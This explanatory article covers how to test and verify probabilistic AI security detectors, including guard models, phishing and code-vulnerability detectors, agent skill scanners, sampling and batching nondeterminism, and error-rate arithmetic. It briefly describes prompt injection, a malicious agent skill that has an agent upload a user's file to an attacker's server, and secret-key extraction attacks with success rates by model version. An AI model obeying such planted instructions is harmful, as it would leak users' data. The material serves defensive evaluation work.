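# Testing and verifying probabilistic generative models used as security detectors

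## What is a probabilistic detector, and what would it mean to verify one?

A security detector is software that takes an input, such as an email, a program, a line in a system log or a prompt typed to a chatbot, and decides whether it is malicious. In one long-standing approach, an engineer writes a description of an attack, called a signature, and the software compares each input with it. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, contrasts signatures with anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. Security teams now also use generative models as detectors. A generative model represents a probability distribution over text or other data, so it can score how likely a given text is or produce new text. Large language models are the best-known examples.

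A detector is the whole pipeline that turns an input into a verdict, such as block or allow. It includes the model, the prompt, the decoding settings that control how the model picks each word, the parser that extracts an answer from the output, the threshold, and any rules around them. Changing any of these parts can change the error rates, even if the model stays the same.

### Four designs

The design closest to anomaly detection uses the model purely as a measure of surprise. Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, trained a language model on logs of normal computer activity. Such a model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a probability, conditional on the tokens before it. Their detector, CAPTAIN, combines these probabilities into a perplexity:

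perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × [log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_T] )

Here T is the number of tokens in the log entry and q₁, q₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave them, taking recent log entries into account. The perplexity would be 2 if every token had probability 1/2, and 50 if every token had probability 1/50. CAPTAIN smooths the values over neighbouring entries and flags any entry whose smoothed value exceeds a threshold. According to *LogCDM* (2026), most deep-learning log detectors since DeepLog in 2017 also score a session by how surprising its events are. The score measures only how improbable an entry is, so the design assumes that attacks look improbable to a model of normal logs. On one of the ten test sets that Otsu and colleagues used, attack entries tended to look less surprising than benign ones.

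A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to classify another model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. It doesn't have to write anything. Software can stop at the position where the answer is due and read off the probabilities of the possible answer tokens. The ShieldGemma Team at Google (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, described a simple version for content moderation, in which the prompt asks whether a text violates a policy and the answer is Yes or No. With the two tuning constants at the values that the team used in its experiments, the formula reduces to

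score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If Yes has probability 0.30 and No has 0.10, the score is 0.75, which looks normal even though 60% of the probability is on tokens that are not answers. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) shows how this can happen in practice. The guard model WildGuard puts its verdict after the words "Harmful request:", so software that reads the first generated token compares two labels that hold almost none of the probability. To address this, the study recorded the total probability on both labels and treated any total not close to 1 as a format failure. *SelfGrader* (2026) applies the same reading of token scores to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get a model past its safety rules.

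Other detectors let the language model write its verdict out. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), the prompt contains a C or C++ function and asks for step-by-step reasoning about it, with line numbers, and then a final line that reads either VULNERABLE or SAFE. A parser looks for that line. (A prompt can just as well ask for a number, say from 0 to 100, and leave the cut-off to a threshold.)

A detector that gives written answers can return "uncertain" as well as "phishing" or "benign", and somebody has to decide how to handle that answer. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) reports that a GPT model recognised 93.86% of phishing websites, wrongly labelled 2.88% of benign sites as phishing, and answered "uncertain" for another 22.22% of benign sites. A web gateway has to either load a page or block it. If it blocks the uncertain sites, it blocks about 25% of legitimate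 sites in total. If it loads them, it blocks only 2.88% of legitimate sites, but it also loads any phishing site marked uncertain. This choice takes one line of code and affects the results here more than most changes of model would.

The last design is an agent that reads files and lists findings. A finding is one reported problem, usually with a type, a location and a written explanation. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested such an agent on code at Airbnb. The agent can read a file, list a directory and search file names for up to 60 turns, and must then return its findings in SARIF, a structured format for the results of code analysis. The prompt tells the model to leave out findings below 0.7 confidence, so part of the threshold is an instruction that the model may not apply consistently. In *RealVuln*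 (2026), each finding must include a weakness category, a file, a line number and a severity. The benchmark's software discards findings that still break the format after an attempted repair, so a model can describe a real vulnerability correctly and still be scored as having missed it. To turn a list of findings into a verdict, a team also needs a rule such as "block the change if any finding has high severity".

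### Two senses of "probabilistic"

People call all four designs probabilistic, and they mean two different things by it.

In one sense, a detector is probabilistic if it outputs a probability distribution. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes an ordinary classifier of this kind for prompts in Bangla. It computes a probability for each risk class. The system refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to review if the classifier's uncertainty is at least 0.45, and lets it pass if not. The same prompt produces the same numbers and the same action every time. Most neural classifiers are also fixed functions that output probabilities.

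The other meaning is that the output is a random draw. A language model that writes text usually picks each token at random, weighted by its probability, and two runs that differ at one token can end in opposite verdicts. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) repeated identical code scans five times, and half of the model findings that matched no reference finding appeared in only one run. (Snyk sells a competing deterministic scanner.) A detector's architecture does not determine which meaning applies. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a prompt classifier that generates its label as text instead of scoring a fixed set of classes. This classifier is in principle a fixed function if its decoding settings always take the most likely token, but its output is a random draw if they sample.

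Microsoft (2025) uses "probabilistic" more loosely. It applies the word to defences against prompt injection (text planted in a web page or email that a language model treats as an instruction) that lower the chance of an attack but may miss some, and it attributes this to randomness in the system. But missing attacks and being random are separate problems, since a classifier with no randomness can still miss an attack, and will then miss that attack every time.

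Some notation helps to keep them apart. Let x be the input and y the raw output, whether that is a number, a text or a list of findings. The model and its decoding settings define a distribution p(y | x). The parser turns y into a score s(y), and the detector flags the input if s(y) is at least the threshold τ. The probability that the detector flags x is then

r(x) = the sum of p(y | x) over all outputs y with s(y) ≥ τ

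A written verdict fits the same scheme if the parser scores "malicious" as 1 and "safe" as 0.

| Detector | Raw output | What makes the verdict | r(x), in principle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature rule | match or no match | the rule itself | 0 or 1 |
| Ordinary classifier | class probabilities | threshold | 0 or 1 |
| Likelihood model | perplexity | threshold | 0 or 1 |
| Guard model read from token probabilities | score for "unsafe" | threshold | 0 or 1 |
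| Language model that writes a verdict | text | parser, plus a rule for unclear answers | anywhere from 0 to 1 if sampled |
| Agent that lists findings | structured list | parser, plus a rule on severity or number | anywhere from 0 to 1 if sampled |

If an ordinary classifier gives an email a 0.51 probability of phishing and the threshold is 0.5, r(x) is still 1. This is because r(x) describes the detector's behaviour, whereas the 0.51 is an estimate about the email, and whether to trust it depends on the classifier's calibration.

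Suppose a fixed detector and a random detector each catch 90% of phishing emails. The fixed detector always misses the same 10%, while the random one catches each email with probability 0.9. If the random detector's draws are independent, an attacker who sends ten copies of one message gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The fixed detector blocks every copy of most messages, but an attacker who finds a message it misses can send that message to the entire company.

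### Error rates and the base rate

Four quantities describe how often a detector is right. Recall is the share of malicious inputs that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious, and prevalence is the share of all inputs that are malicious. For a detector with random verdicts, recall is the average of r(x) over malicious inputs and FPR is the average over legitimate ones. Bayes' theorem links the four:

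precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × FPR)

Suppose a company receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing, and its detector has 90% recall and a 1% FPR. The detector flags 450 of the 500 phishing emails and 495 of the 49,500 legitimate ones. The security team therefore sees 945 alerts a day, of which 48% are phishing (the detector's precision). Perfect recall would raise precision to only 50%, while cutting the FPR to 0.1% instead would raise it to 90%. If only one email in a thousand were phishing, the original detector's precision would fall to 8%.

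Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection in 2000, with less favorable numbers. He imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000. With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, precision is only 66% at perfect recall and 58% at 70% recall. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2% even at perfect recall. He concluded that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do, because they lead the person reading the alerts to stop reading them. His evidence for this reaction came from studies of industrial plant operators, as nobody had run the experiment with security staff.

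Language models show the same effect. In the English-language part of a test in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both had a recall of 88.9%. GPT-4o had an FPR of 10.0% and a precision of 32.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4 had an FPR of 2.4% and a precision of 66.7%. These figures imply that about 5% of the test emails were phishing. At a prevalence of 1%, precision would fall to roughly 8% for GPT-4o and 27% for Claude Sonnet 4. The published percentages also fit a set of 9 phishing and 170 legitimate emails exactly, in which case each model caught eight of the nine phishing emails, though a larger set in the same proportions would fit too.

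Those models are old by now, but newer ones still have the problem. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests prompt-injection detection on web pages. Among the frontier models it covers, Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest FPR, at 3.77% to 4.84% depending on how the page is presented. If 1 page in 100 carried an injection, about four out of five alerts from a detector with that FPR and perfect recall would be false. Benign pages in a benchmark may be harder to judge than ordinary ones, so the FPR on real traffic could be lower.

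Some tests cannot supply all four numbers. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri measured only recall. With the original production prompt, GPT-5.5 found 52.5% of 40 known vulnerabilities when it reviewed the code changes that had introduced them. Their list contains only vulnerabilities that somebody had already reported and confirmed, so any other finding might be a false alarm or a new discovery. They rightly declined to count such findings as either, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms a developer would face for each real bug.

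### Testing, guarantees and proof

Verifying a detector can mean testing it, giving a statistical guarantee for it, or proving something about it. Doing one of these does not accomplish the others.

Testing a detector means running it on a sample of labelled inputs and counting its errors. The resulting error rates are evidence about inputs like those in the sample, and may not hold for other inputs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) illustrates this by re-examining PIGuard, a released prompt-injection detector. With the threshold set for a 1% FPR, PIGuard catches nearly every injection in the benchmark BIPIA, which includes email and table tasks. At the same FPR, it misses almost every injection in the tool outputs that a software agent handles. Both results are sound, but anyone who had seen only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other setting.

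A statistical guarantee is a bound on an error rate that holds under stated assumptions. One example is an FPR of at most 1% on future emails, with 95% confidence, provided that future emails are exchangeable with the calibration emails, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change their joint distribution. Conformal methods for setting thresholds give bounds of this general type. A threshold tuned to meet a target on calibration data does not by itself give such a bound, though it is easily mistaken for one. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) chose a threshold that wrongly quarantined no more than 0.5% of clean search results in its calibration data. That limit applied only to the calibration sample and left no margin for new data, and the threshold quarantined 0.59% to 0.65% of clean results in the test data.

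Formal verification is a proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried. The proof can be trivial for a signature rule that blocks every file whose fingerprint is on a list, because the property follows directly from the rule. For a neural detector the property is usually narrower, for example that replacing up to three words in a given email never changes the verdict. If the verdict is a random draw, the proof has to be about r(x), for example that it stays above 0.99 for every email in the set. These proofs don't show that the verdict is correct. A detector can wrongly allow a phishing email even when there is a valid proof that small edits won't change its verdict.

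Ideally, we would prove that the detector flags an input exactly when it is malicious. That requires a formal specification of "malicious", and no complete one exists, partly because malice often depends on facts outside the input. An email reading "please pay the attached invoice by Friday" may be legitimate from a supplier and fraudulent from an impostor, and no function of the text alone can classify both correctly. More context helps, but intent and permission are often missing from any record the detector could read. Axelsson noted the related case of insiders who abuse legitimate privileges in ways that are hard to write into a security policy.

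Microsoft counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend, and that impact depends on what the surrounding application can do. Whether a code change is exploitable can likewise depend on other changes. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri describe vulnerabilities that took two changes to create, where one change adds the flawed code behind a switch and a later one turns the switch on. Neither change is exploitable alone. They excluded such cases when testing their agent, which is sensible for a test, but anyone writing a specification would have to decide which change the agent should flag.

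In practice, written policies and human judgement fill the gap. For *ShieldGemma*, three people judged each example against a policy written in ordinary English, and the majority decided the label. Testers can measure how often a detector disagrees with such labels and, under suitable assumptions, put a bound on that rate. A proof needs a more exact specification, and the properties that can feasibly be proved are usually proxies for safety. In 2025, Microsoft still called deterministic detection of prompt injection an open research problem. It does block certain known routes for leaking data outright, such as image links that carry the data to an attacker's server, and this defence works whether or not a detector recognises the injection.

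## Why can the same input get different verdicts?

A detector can give conflicting verdicts on one input whenever r(x), the probability that it flags that input, lies strictly between 0 and 1. Random sampling is the obvious cause. Verdicts can also change without sampling, because of rounding errors on the server, a reworded prompt, different evidence, or a new model served under the same name.

### Sampling and the first few words

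Before writing each token, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, K is the size of the vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, work through an example with four candidate tokens whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

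| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most software instead takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

Because each token depends on the ones before it, an early draw can decide the verdict. Suppose a detector is reviewing a C function and has written "The length of the input is". The next token is either "checked", with a logit of 2, or "never", with a logit of 1, and all others are negligible. At a temperature of 1, 73% of runs continue with "checked" and 27% with "never". If 95% of the first group end in SAFE and 90% of the second group end in VULNERABLE, then

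r(x) = 0.73 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.90 ≈ 0.28

The same function therefore gets flagged in 28% of runs, mostly because of one word in the first sentence.

Sampling is still repeatable in principle. Software draws its random numbers from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. In the example, it might draw a number between 0 and 1 and write "checked" if the number is below 0.731. The same seed gives the same word as long as the boundary stays at 0.731. If the number falls very close to the boundary, a tiny error in the probabilities can change the word.

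### Rounding at temperature zero

Such errors occur because computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of an addition can depend on its order:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Adding 0.1 to 1e20 (a 1 followed by twenty zeros) doesn't change it at the available precision, so the first line loses the 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits of its logits.

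*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He's September 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the order of addition changes because of how servers group requests. Many people had attributed the variation to the processor cores of a graphics chip (GPU) finishing in an unpredictable order, but a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and low-level GPU routines, called kernels, divide up the work according to the batch's size. In a large batch, one core can compute a whole sum. In a small one, a kernel may split the sum between several cores and then add the partial results. The order of addition therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. An identical batch would give identical answers, but no user controls what the others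 send.

Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company switched to kernels that keep the same order of operations for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is good evidence that changes in that order caused the differences, although it comes from one prompt. Both birthplaces are correct, so two texts can differ without leading to different verdicts.

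With greedy decoding, a rounding error matters only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), and at all 62 the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. Nothing changed when they ran the text alone a second time.

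A rate of 0.19% per token matters little for a guard model that gives its verdict in one token. But if positions changed independently at that rate, 61% of 500-token explanations would contain at least one changed token. Real changes aren't independent, but longer answers offer more chances for one. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers that a Llama model generated alone with answers it generated in mixed traffic. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most pairs diverged again almost immediately.

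The number format also has a large effect. Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps 7 bits for the digits of a number, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In one BF16 example, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, over 90% of answers to a set of mathematics problems differed somewhere between the 12 setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. (Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of threads, which is the explanation that Thinking Machines disputes, but their measurements don't depend on it.)

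The paper's best-known figure, a 9% standard deviation in accuracy across the 12 setups, should be read with care because it comes from a contest with only 30 problems, where one answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. On the larger problem set, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point, even though nearly all of its answers varied in wording. So most changes in the text had little effect on the total score. Individual answers may have changed more than this suggests, because a newly solved problem offsets a newly missed one. For the same reason, a security team should compare verdicts input by input.

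A test can also miss the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the gap between the two leading logits at about 54% of positions in 384-token texts with batches of 8 or 16. With a batch of 32, or with 512-token texts at any of these batch sizes, it didn't change the gap at any position. Someone who tested only at 512 tokens would have concluded that the model was deterministic. They rightly say that a flip rate means little without the sequence length and batch size.

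### What repeatable arithmetic costs

Thinking Machines' remedy is batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Generating 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds on standard software and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 seconds once the company had improved the one for attention. Gond and colleagues found that batch-invariant matrix multiplication was 63% slower than the standard version on their GPU, compared with about 20% slower in Thinking Machines' tests. One request that needed a deterministic answer could also slow down all the others, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels. A server handling 11 ordinary requests generated 931 tokens per second, but only about 415 when one of the 11 had to be deterministic. Thinking Machines had not optimised these kernels, so better ones may reduce the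 slowdown.

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues propose instead, generates tokens in the usual fast way and then checks them by recomputing them in windows of a fixed size. The fixed size keeps the order of addition the same. The server sends the user the tokens that match. At a mismatch, it returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no such rollback. The server checks only requests that ask for determinism, which would suit a company that runs its detector and its ordinary chatbots on the same server.

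Computing in FP32 is simpler, but Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, uses 34% less memory than full FP32 by storing the model's weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation. Up to 3.4% of answers still diverged with LayerCast.

All of these methods change how the model runs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model itself, so that fewer tokens would be nearly tied. Their method, margin regularisation, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

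loss = cross-entropy + λ × max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and m is the target gap between the logits. The penalty is zero if the gap is at least m. They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the rounding errors they measured, because rounding could lower the first logit and raise the second, each by that percentile value.

On school mathematics problems, training with the penalty reduced the share of answers that changed with batching from 53.8% under ordinary fine-tuning to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The benefit did not carry over to a programming task, and the models tested had at most about half a billion parameters. The penalty also favours whichever token already has the highest logit, whether or not it is right. This is a poor trade for a detector, since more than a third of answers still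 changed and the model made more mistakes.

These remedies mostly help teams that run their own models. A team that calls a model through a provider's interface can't replace the kernels or see the batch. Some providers accept a seed but, according to Hydari and Iqbal, may promise only best-effort determinism.

### Prompts, evidence and tools

Even with perfect arithmetic, a model gives the same answer only if it receives the same tokens. A detector usually builds its prompt from a template, the input and perhaps some retrieved evidence, and a difference in any of them can change the probabilities of every token that follows. In the *BrowseSafe++* results in the previous section, for example, Claude Opus 5.5's false positive rate varied somewhat with how the prompt presented a web page. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security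 and judged that 23 had, or probably had, a problem with prompt wording, such as using one fixed prompt for models that expect different formats.

The order of the evidence can change the verdict. Suppose a phishing detector looks up a domain's registration record, a threat report and earlier emails from the sender. The search system may return the same three documents in a different order tomorrow, so the model would receive a different sequence of tokens and might reach a different verdict. Sorting the documents by a fixed rule removes this variation between runs. The team should also shuffle the documents and count how many verdicts change, because sorting doesn't show that the chosen order is a good one.

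An agent has more ways to vary because it chooses part of its own evidence. Hydari and Iqbal describe a loop in which the model writes text, software reads an action from it, a tool returns a result, and the result goes into the next prompt. In one of their examples, which are for teaching and are not measurements, two runs write almost the same database query, but one asks for records with the status "active" and the other for "active" or "pending". The second query can return more records, so the two runs may then reason about different data.

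If a code-review agent opens the login code in one run but spends its turns on the test files in another, it can report a flaw in the login code only in the first run. The evidence can also change between runs, for instance when a phishing page goes offline. A team can record every tool result and replay it during a test, which keeps the evidence fixed as long as the agent makes the same calls. If the agent asks for a file that it did not open in the recorded run, there is no result to replay.

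### A different model under the same name

Providers update their models, sometimes without changing the name customers use. Publishers of open models also offer quantised versions, which store the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Evertz and colleagues found that 53 of the 72 papers did not identify their model precisely enough for others to use the same one. None of the 53 discussed this as a limitation.

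To find out how much this matters, they repeated an earlier study of hate-speech detection on Twitter (now X). The original paper had said only that it used "GPT-4", so they tried three versions from that family:

| Version | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4-0613 | 87.07% | 82.05% | 88.70% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 95.52% | 41.03% | 77.16% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 88.07% | 61.54% | 82.45% |

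These percentages exactly fit a test set of 156 hateful and 260 normal tweets. On those numbers, the three versions caught 128, 64 and 96 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 19, 3 and 13 normal ones. Evertz and colleagues found from the written answers that the two later versions applied a stricter definition of hate. GPT-4.1, for example, called one insulting tweet toxic but not hateful because it did not incite violence or hatred. The researchers acknowledge that a better prompt might fix this. But if a provider made such a change without announcing it, a team would have no reason to rewrite its prompt until someone noticed the missed cases.

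Resistance to attack also changed between versions. In a second experiment, Evertz and colleagues gave each model a secret key and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts, and the next version revealed it in 16.11%.

Quantisation had large but irregular effects. CodeLlama, an open model for programming, revealed the key in 18.21% of attempts without quantisation and 69.52% with 2-bit weights, in versions from the distributor Ollama. Llama 2 from the same distributor revealed the key less often with 2-bit weights (1.61%) than without quantisation (6.14%). Bit count alone doesn't identify a model either. With 4-bit weights, CodeLlama revealed the key in 15.49% of attempts in Ollama's version and 58.16% in one from another distributor, TheBloke. The experiment tested whether models keep secrets, and quantisation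 may affect detection differently. Still, testing a full-precision detector doesn't establish how a quantised copy, deployed to save money, will behave.

### What to record

The inference engine, the software that runs the model, is easy to leave out of a report. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey by Pape and colleagues (2026) of papers that ran language models locally. Among those that released no code, only about 36% named the engine. Pape and colleagues also ran one model on five engines with the same weights, prompts, number format and hardware, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by 16.6 percentage points. Some of that variation came from default settings that a careful user could correct.

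Output limits and parsers can matter even more. Verma tested an 8-billion-parameter model on the same kind of mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of its answers. Accuracy was 51.55% with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024, because the shorter limit cut off more than half of the answers. If a code detector reasons first and writes SAFE or VULNERABLE on its last line, the limit can cut off that line, and the verdict then depends on how the parser handles an unfinished answer. Verma also applied three parsing rules to one fixed set of answers, and the measured accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

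For another team to reproduce a detector's results, the record should therefore include at least the following:

| Part | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Model | exact snapshot or commit, tokenizer version, quantisation level and its publisher, date of access |
| Prompt | the full text that the model received, including the chat template and the evidence in its original order |
| Decoding | temperature, any limits on which tokens the software may draw, seed, maximum output length |
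| Execution | inference engine and version, attention software, number format, type and number of GPUs, batch size, sequence length |
| Verdict | parser version, threshold, retries, treatment of unclear or unfinished answers |
| Agent | every tool call and its result, in order, with the state of any files or databases it read |
| Results | the raw output for each input and each run |

A team that uses a hosted model won't know the batch size and may not know the hardware, and it should say so. Raw outputs are especially valuable here because the provider may withdraw the snapshot. Nobody could then repeat the runs, but other researchers could still apply a different parser or threshold to the saved text.

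### Repeatable verdicts can be wrong

Deterministic runs are useful for finding faults. If a team changes only the prompt and the verdict changes, the new prompt caused the difference. These runs are much less useful for checking whether the verdict is right.

The detector flags the C function from the earlier example in 28% of runs. If the team fixes the seed and the arithmetic, every run will give the same verdict, which will be SAFE for about 72% of possible seeds and VULNERABLE for the rest. If the function is vulnerable and the team's seed gives SAFE, repeating the run will no longer reveal that the model often gives the opposite answer, but a few runs with different seeds probably would.

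Determinism also guarantees the same verdict only for identical input. If a programmer renames a variable or adds a comment, the model receives different tokens and computes different logits, so "never" may now score higher than "checked" even though the function behaves as before. Batch-invariant kernels would reproduce both verdicts on every run, although at least one must be wrong.

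## How often do verdicts change between identical runs?

To measure repeatability, a tester runs a detector several times on the same inputs, without deliberately changing anything, and compares the verdicts for each input. Several research teams did this in 2026, mostly with tools that look for malicious add-ons or vulnerable code. The tools' overall scores usually changed little between runs, but the inputs and lines of code they flagged often changed a lot.

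### Measures of repeatability

The flip rate is the share of inputs whose verdict is not the same in all repeated runs. It depends on the number of runs. If a detector flags an input with probability r and the runs are independent, then over n runs

probability of mixed verdicts = 1 − rⁿ − (1 − r)ⁿ

The detector flags the C function from the previous section in 28% of runs, so the function would get mixed verdicts in 60% of three-run tests, 80% of five-run tests and 96% of ten-run tests. A flip rate of 10% over ten runs therefore indicates a more consistent detector than a flip rate of 10% over three runs.

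Modal agreement is less sensitive to the number of runs. For each input, the tester finds the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. The tester then averages these shares over all inputs. The result can make a detector seem more consistent than it is, because with two possible verdicts it can't fall below 50%, and verdicts chosen by coin toss would score about 62% over ten runs.

In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026), Claude models wrote and repaired Python programs, and two conventional scanners then checked the code. The paper reports a modal agreement of about 81% over ten runs, with only about 8 of the 26 tasks, on average, getting the same verdict every time. The models wrote new code in every run, so these figures describe the variation in that code, not the repeatability of a detector.

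Detectors that list findings need different measures, because there is no fixed list of inputs to compare. One measure divides the number of findings that appear in every run (the intersection) by the number of distinct findings that appear in at least one run (the union). If one scan reports bugs A, B and C and the next reports B, C and D, the intersection has two bugs, the union has four, and the share is 50%. This share also tends to fall as runs are added, because an extra run can enlarge the union or shrink the intersection, but never the reverse.

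The share also depends on what counts as the same finding. If two findings match only if they have the same line number, a scanner that places one bug on line 40 in the first run and line 42 in the second is counted as reporting two findings, neither of which recurred.

### Stable scores can hide changing verdicts

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads to carry out a particular task. Anyone can publish a skill on a public hub such as ClawHub, and a malicious one might tell the agent to upload a user's file to an attacker's server as a "validation" step. Hubs therefore scan the skills with automated detectors. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six of these detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. (The table of datasets adds up to 1,477 skills, although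 the abstract says 1,147.)

Two of the datasets contain "wild" skills, which other researchers had collected from public hubs. Yang and colleagues checked those labels by hand. In MalWild, one of the two, the original researchers had labelled all 157 skills malicious. Yang and colleagues confirmed only 95, dropped some as risky or ambiguous, and reclassified the other 34 as benign, so all the benign skills in MalWild had looked malicious to the original researchers.

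The most accurate detector was skill-vetter, an agent that follows a written checklist. With the language model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of benign ones. Cisco's skill-scanner, with the same model, caught 95.1% of malicious skills but blocked 17.8% of benign ones. ClawHub's own rule-based detector blocked no benign skills but caught only 7.4% of malicious ones.

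Yang and colleagues then ran each of the four detectors that use a language model three times, with Qwen3.6 and unchanged settings. They compared the runs by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of F1 on the two wild datasets, along with the flip rates.

| Detector | F1, MalWild | Flip rate, MalWild | F1, MalSkillBench-Wild | Flip rate, MalSkillBench-Wild | Flip rate, five synthetic datasets |
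| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| skill-scanner | 0.899 ± 0.010 | 16.3% | 0.974 ± 0.003 | 2.4% | 1.2% to 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | 0.888 ± 0.020 | 33.3% | 0.967 ± 0.004 | 10.2% | 2.5% to 11.0% |
| skillspector | 0.654 ± 0.027 | 57.4% | 0.617 ± 0.016 | 42.2% | 11.7% to 39.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 0.729 ± 0.061 | 64.3% | 0.891 ± 0.011 | 31.9% | 11.2% to 24.4% |

Across the four detectors and seven datasets, the standard deviation of F1 exceeded 0.02 in only 5 of 28 cases. Yet skill-vetter, the most accurate detector overall, changed its verdict on a third of MalWild skills, NVIDIA's skillspector on 57.4%, and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard on 64.3%. Random 50/50 guesses would give mixed verdicts on 75% of skills over three runs, so the last two detectors were not far from guessing on many individual skills. A hub that scanned each skill once would block or publish many of them by chance.

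F1 can stay steady while many verdicts change, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 95 malicious skills in one run. In the next, it misses 20 of those 60 but catches 19 it had missed, for a total of 59. Recall falls only from 63% to 62%, although 39 verdicts have changed. The flip rate depends on the sum of the losses and gains, but the change in recall depends only on their difference. In F1, a newly missed attack can also offset a false alarm that has gone away.

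Many verdicts can change between identical runs while F1 stays nearly the same. For skillspector on MalSkillBench-Wild, 42.2% of verdicts changed, but F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.016. The two cases with the highest flip rates are weaker examples because their F1 also moved more than usual.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) shows the cancelling even more clearly. It asked six models to find one known vulnerability in each of four plugins for the website software WordPress, using five prompts and three runs. Each model therefore had 20 pairs of plugin and prompt. Qwen 3.5 found the vulnerability for exactly 7 of the 20 pairs in each run, but the outcome changed between runs for half of the pairs. The detection rate alone would make this model look perfectly repeatable. The share of pairs with the same outcome in all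 three runs ranged from 50% for the two Qwen models to 95% for Gemini 3.1.

Changes in individual verdicts do not always cancel out in the total. Yang and colleagues also improved skill-vetter's prompt and tested it on another dataset with 154 malicious skills. With the model DeepSeek-V4, the improved version missed an average of 65 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 22, so a single run could have made the new prompt look far better or far worse than its average.

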